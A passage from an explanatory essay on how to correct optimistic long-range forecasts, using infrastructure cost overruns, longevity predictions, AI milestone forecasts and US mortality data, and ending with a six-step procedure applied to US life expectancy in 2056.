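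The UK Treasury made such adjustments official policy in 2003. *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells officials to adjust estimates of cost, benefits and duration using data from similar projects, and then to allow for anything unusual about the new one. Officials who lack such data can use standard percentages. These come from a study by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, according to *Optimism bias*, a copy of the guidance published by the Welsh health service.

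The best evidence that this worked is Park (2021), *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. Mott MacDonald had found an average overrun of 38% in 50 large public projects. Among 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003, the average overrun was 5%. The planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects stayed within it.

The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the method's benefit. The two figures come from different studies of different projects, and Park included only finished projects, which leaves out some of the worst. American planners did not use the method, yet 68 of their projects went over budget by only 8% on average. Their budgets included a larger allowance for risk. When Park adjusted the British budgets to match, the British projects came in 5% below budget, about 12 percentage points better than the American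 ones. For roads alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

The planners' success rates are better evidence. American budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance of avoiding an overrun, but only 53% of projects avoided one. Even in Britain, though, the method did not make individual projects predictable, as one came in 58% under budget and another went 176% over.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that most comparisons favoured reference class forecasting over other methods. An Icelandic study found little reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate. A Turkish study found that it worked best early in a project and that other statistical methods did better once a design existed. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* describes a Danish project costing 23.6 billion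 kroner that missed its objectives despite using the method. Planners who know that someone will add 40% to their first estimate can also cancel the correction by lowering that estimate.

Nobody has yet cured ageing or built human-level AI, so there are no completed projects from which to calculate an uplift. The closest substitute is a forecaster's own record. In 2004 Aubrey de Grey expected a large extension of mouse lifespan within ten years, and 22 years later it hadn't happened. Stretching his current forecast of 15 years for longevity escape velocity by the same factor, at least 2.2, would move it from 2041 to 2059 or later. But that factor comes from a single forecast, which de Grey had made conditional on funding that never came.

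Benjamin Todd found that what the leaders of AI companies expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months. Doubling the time they gave in such short-range forecasts would therefore have been a reasonable correction, but the finding is of little use for correcting forecasts of events decades away.

### Discounting by motive

A simpler approach is to discount every enthusiast's forecast by the same amount. The table shows the effect of doubling the horizon of five forecasts, as a sceptical reader might have done. The researchers in the last row were a broad group, and many were not enthusiasts, but outsiders often treat them as interested parties.

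| Forecast | Date named | With horizon doubled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | 1977 | 1997 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001: life expectancy rises by over a year per year | 2011 | 2021 | No sustained rise by 2026 |
| De Grey, 2004: large extension of mouse lifespan | 2014 | 2024 | Not by 2026 |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | July 2026 | July 2027 | September 2026 |
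| AI researchers, 2022: AI proves publishable theorems | 2037 | 2052 | 2026 |

Doubling the predicted time was too small a correction for the two longevity forecasts and Simon's forecast, but it would have made both recent AI forecasts less accurate. A larger correction would have helped the first three more but made the last two even less accurate.

The blogger Dan Luu quotes Kurzweil's 2001 forecast in a review of famous futurists. The date in that forecast, 2011, has passed, while the dates Kurzweil has given since 2018 are still in the future. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15. Since then it has slipped by only about three years in ten, so even one person's forecasts do not slip at a steady rate.

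A discount can also apply to probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching the olympiad gold standard by 2025. AI did reach it, so halving their forecast because specialists care about their field would have worsened their Brier score from 0.84 to 0.92. Climate specialists in the same tournament were too hopeful about hydrogen prices, so a discount would have improved that forecast.

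Knowing a forecaster's motive is still useful because it suggests what to check. An outsider should look for definitions that are easier to meet, funding conditions that the headline omits, and forecasters who grade themselves generously. Any such problem is a better basis for correcting a forecast than the motive itself.

### Near-term milestones

Milestones let an outsider learn something before the main forecast falls due. How much they reveal depends on what each side had expected.

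Suppose a reader gives equal credence to an optimist, who thinks a mouse result is 90% likely within ten years, and a sceptic, who thinks it is 5% likely. Ten years pass without the result. The optimist had given that outcome a 10% chance and the sceptic 95%, so the reader's credence in the optimist should fall from 50% to 10 / (10 + 95), or about 10%.

Now suppose both agree that the work will fail without money, which has only a 20% chance of arriving. The optimist's overall chance of failure is then 82%, and the sceptic's is 99%. After the same missed deadline, the reader's credence in the optimist falls only to 45%. This is roughly why the missed mouse date of 2014 is weaker evidence against de Grey than it first appears. The mouse study that the LEV Foundation completed in 2025 is more informative, because researchers did carry out the experiment.

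AI milestones have been more useful because many of their deadlines arrived quickly. A reader who trusted AI specialists and superforecasters equally in 2022 should have favored the specialists by odds of 8.6 to 2.3 after the olympiad result. That extra trust applies mainly to similar short-range questions.

A correctly predicted milestone can also mislead if the forecaster is wrong about what follows from it. Luu notes that the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Hans Moravec was right that computing power would become cheap, but this did not bring intelligence by itself. In longevity research, a drug could turn back an ageing clock without helping patients live longer.

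### Wider ranges

One way to test a range is to build it from old data and check it against newer data. Between 1900 and 1982, American death rates at 65 and over went through four spells, with annual changes between a rise of 0.06% and a fall of 1.86%. A range set in 1982 with those limits would have contained all three spells that followed, when rates fell by 0.29%, 1.80% and 0.57% a year. The test is slightly generous, because the actuaries chose the start and end of each spell afterwards.

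Under that range, death rates after 15 years could be anywhere from 25% lower to 1% higher. Such a wide range may frustrate pension fund managers, but the Trustees' much narrower scenarios for 2024 to 2050 would not have covered what happened in five of the seven periods since 1900.

AI forecasters needed wider ranges even more. In the 2022 survey of researchers, eight of the nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 arrived before the 90% range began. Adding years only at the late end, as people often do when they suspect forecasters are too enthusiastic, would not have brought any of those eight into range.

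For a yes-or-no question, widening the range means moving the probability towards 50%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold. Moving that halfway to 50%, to about 26%, would have cut their Brier score from 0.95 to 0.55. If AI had failed, the same change would have raised their score from almost zero to 0.07. The adjustment improves the average score if more than about one in seven events that forecasters consider this unlikely actually happen.

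### Updating often

New data usually help, but forecasters can give them too much weight. The next table compares two ways of forecasting, at each turning point, the yearly fall in death rates among older Americans. One assumes the pace of the most recent period will continue, and the other uses the average pace since 1900.

| Forecast made in | Latest spell | Average since 1900 | What followed |
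|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1.86% | 0.78% | 0.29% |
| 1999 | 0.29% | 0.69% | 1.80% |
| 2009 | 1.80% | 0.79% | 0.57% |

Forecasts that extended the latest spell missed by 1.4 percentage points on average, while those that used the long-run average missed by 0.6. These dates were the hardest for extending a trend, because a new spell was about to begin. The latest trend would have done better in the middle of a spell, but a forecaster can't tell at the time whether a spell is in its middle or about to end.

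In AI, following the latest trend worked better. Todd's midpoints between the old, slower trend and the new, faster one were too low, because the fast trend continued and then sped up. That does not prove the next turning point is far away, and there have been too few cycles of AI progress to calculate a reliable average.

Forecasters can change a date without learning from their error, so an update deserves more credit when they explain which assumption failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine in the 1970s. When it didn't come, Luu reports, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" and later wrote a book with even worse predictions. The British actuaries' account of the slowdown since 2011, in *Calibrating tomorrow*, does explain which assumption failed, even though the official long-run rate has changed very little.

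### Averages, panels and scenarios

Averaging several groups' forecasts protects against trusting the worst one. It helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel.

Someone who couldn't tell in advance whether to trust the Trustees or their panels would have avoided the largest errors by averaging their forecasts, even though both erred in the same direction each time. In 1999 both assumed a slower fall in death rates than the actual 1.06% a year over the next 25 years. In 2011 both assumed a faster fall than the actual 0.57% a year between 2009 and 2024. The average was less accurate than the better forecast each time, but its larger miss was 0.39 percentage points, compared with 0.56 for the Trustees and 0.69 for the panels.

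In AI, the groups have recently made the same error, so averaging their forecasts would have helped less. The average of the superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts for olympiad gold was about 5%, which was still far too low.

The method of averaging matters when forecasters disagree strongly. If de Grey gives longevity escape velocity a 50% chance by some date and a sceptic gives it 1%, the simple average is about 25%. Many forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99. The result is about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Neither method shows which forecaster knows more.

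On a mixed panel, people from different fields can challenge each other's assumptions but still share a mistaken view. At a Society of Actuaries seminar in 1997, actuaries, demographers, biologists and economists each estimated how fast death rates would fall in the long run. Their median for ages 65 and over was 0.60% a year, according to the Social Security Administration. That was only slightly above the Trustees' 0.50% and well below the decline that followed, although the seminar's estimate was for later decades.

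Britain's official projections combine an expert panel with high and low scenarios, but this hasn't yet produced accurate forecasts. The Social Market Foundation points out that even the reduced forecast, a gain of 0.12 years per year, is much higher than recent experience supports. Life expectancy rose by only 0.2 years in total between 2012 and 2023.

Scenarios are more useful for planning than for prediction. *Calibrating tomorrow* notes that changing the long-run rate of improvement by a few tenths of a percentage point a year can noticeably alter pension contributions. Faster improvement could also bring forward a rise in the State Pension age by many years. A government can test its plans against each scenario without deciding which is most likely. But nobody can score scenarios unless they have probabilities or dates attached, as some of those in *AI 2027* do.

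### Tournaments and bets

In tournaments, forecasters answer the same precise questions, so judges can compare them fairly. Tournament results showed that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI, which might not have been clear from scattered interviews. Tournaments are much less informative about distant dates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research Luu summarises, found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Some technology trends may be easier to forecast than political events, but few tournament questions have run long enough to measure the difference.

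Bets give people a reason to be careful. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets. The statistician Andrew Gelman observed that most were at even odds and that Caplan was good at choosing whom to bet against. Caplan was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after that deadline.

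Caplan mostly waits for somebody to make an extreme claim and then bets that nothing dramatic will happen. That strategy would have beaten Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, but it would have lost against Schmidt's forecast about mathematics if the deadline had been two months later. Bets about longevity usually settle too late to help. For example, Jay Olshansky and Steven Austad's bet on whether anyone will live to 150 doesn't settle until 2150.

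### What accurate forecasters did differently

Luu graded old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, then compared them with a few forecasters remembered as accurate.

| Forecaster | Share correct | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Great faith in quantum technology, computers and biotechnology |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential trends continue or accelerate |
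| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Existing trends continue |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Detailed knowledge of software |
| Bryan Caplan | 100%, by his own count | Bets against extreme claims |

Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu graded predictions as written and occasionally gave partial credit. The researcher Holden Karnofsky, using other people's grades and a more generous count, rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". Because these assessments differ so much, a percentage means little unless the reader knows the grading rules.

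The percentages also depend on how bold the predictions were. Yegge mostly made moderate forecasts about the next five to ten years of an industry he worked in. A person who predicts only that nothing will change can score well without foreseeing anything important.

The differences in method are more useful. According to Luu, the inaccurate futurists applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about the details and rarely examined their mistakes. Kurzweil's 2001 longevity forecast, for example, said that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year. The figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from poor countries catching up. Extending the American trend would not have given a date for escape velocity.

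Accurate forecasters usually knew their subject well and criticised their own errors. Yegge, for example, thought readers had graded him too generously. But inside knowledge didn't guarantee accuracy. Microsoft's leaders foresaw much of the internet's importance in the 1990s, but Steve Ballmer, with similar access to information, later said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

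In a quick, informal check, pessimistic futurists did no better than optimistic ones. They too tended to rely on one big idea, and most of the catastrophes they predicted did not happen. This is a good reason not to treat pessimism as a correction for optimism.

Luu acknowledges an important weakness in the comparison, which is that the futurists came from an independent list but the accurate forecasters came from memory. The accurate forecasters' shared habits may therefore partly reflect who came to mind. The warning against exponential trends would also have misled people about AI, where training computation and test scores kept growing quickly. Checking what drives a trend is safer than trusting or rejecting all exponential growth.

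### A procedure, applied to 2056

The Social Security Trustees project a US life expectancy of 81.7 years in 2056. A reader could check and correct that figure in six steps.

1. **Write down exactly what the forecast measures.** This one is for period life expectancy at birth, for men and women together, 30 years ahead. Someone planning their own retirement needs a cohort figure instead.

2. **Look up the forecaster's signed errors at a similar horizon.** The Trustees' 1980 forecast for 2000 was too low for men and too high for women, and later reports missed in both directions. That gives no reason to add or subtract a fixed amount.

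3. **Compare the forecast with past periods of the same length.** The Trustees' figures imply that death rates, adjusted for age and sex, will fall by about 21% between 2026 and 2056. They fell by 27% to 29% in the 30-year periods that began in 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980, and by 23% in the 29 years to 2019. A fall of 28% would leave death rates in 2056 about 9% below the Trustees' projection. Since a 10% cut adds roughly a year of life, life expectancy would be about 82.6. The average of the Trustees', the Congressional Budget Office's and the Census Bureau's projections is also 82.6. Progress has been slower recently, so moving about halfway, to a little over 82, seems fair.

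4. **Widen the range using past errors.** Older 20-year forecasts for several rich countries missed by three years on average. Three years either side gives roughly 79 to 85. The bottom of that range would mean almost no progress in 30 years, and the top would mean a gain of about six years, compared with 4.8 between 1980 and 2010. Both are unlikely but possible.

5. **Keep a possible breakthrough separate.** Past death rates contain no treatment for ageing. The reference-class calculation based on Tom Davidson's method gave escape velocity about a 4% chance by 2041, with a range of 1% to 11%. If success added 20 years to life expectancy by 2056, averaging in that 4% chance would raise the forecast by 0.8 years, to about 83. That number would describe neither the likely future nor the one with the breakthrough. It is clearer to give a little over 82 as the main forecast and mention a small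 chance of something far higher.

6. **Decide now what would change the forecast.** The Trustees expect 749 deaths per 100,000 people in 2030, adjusted for age and sex, compared with about 774 in 2025. Their slow scenario has 773 and their fast one 719. A result near either should move the forecast for 2056 only part of the way, because recent spells have been a poor guide to the next one. If the LEV Foundation's next study added a full year to the lives of middle-aged mice, and another laboratory repeated the result, the chance of a breakthrough should rise well before death rates change.
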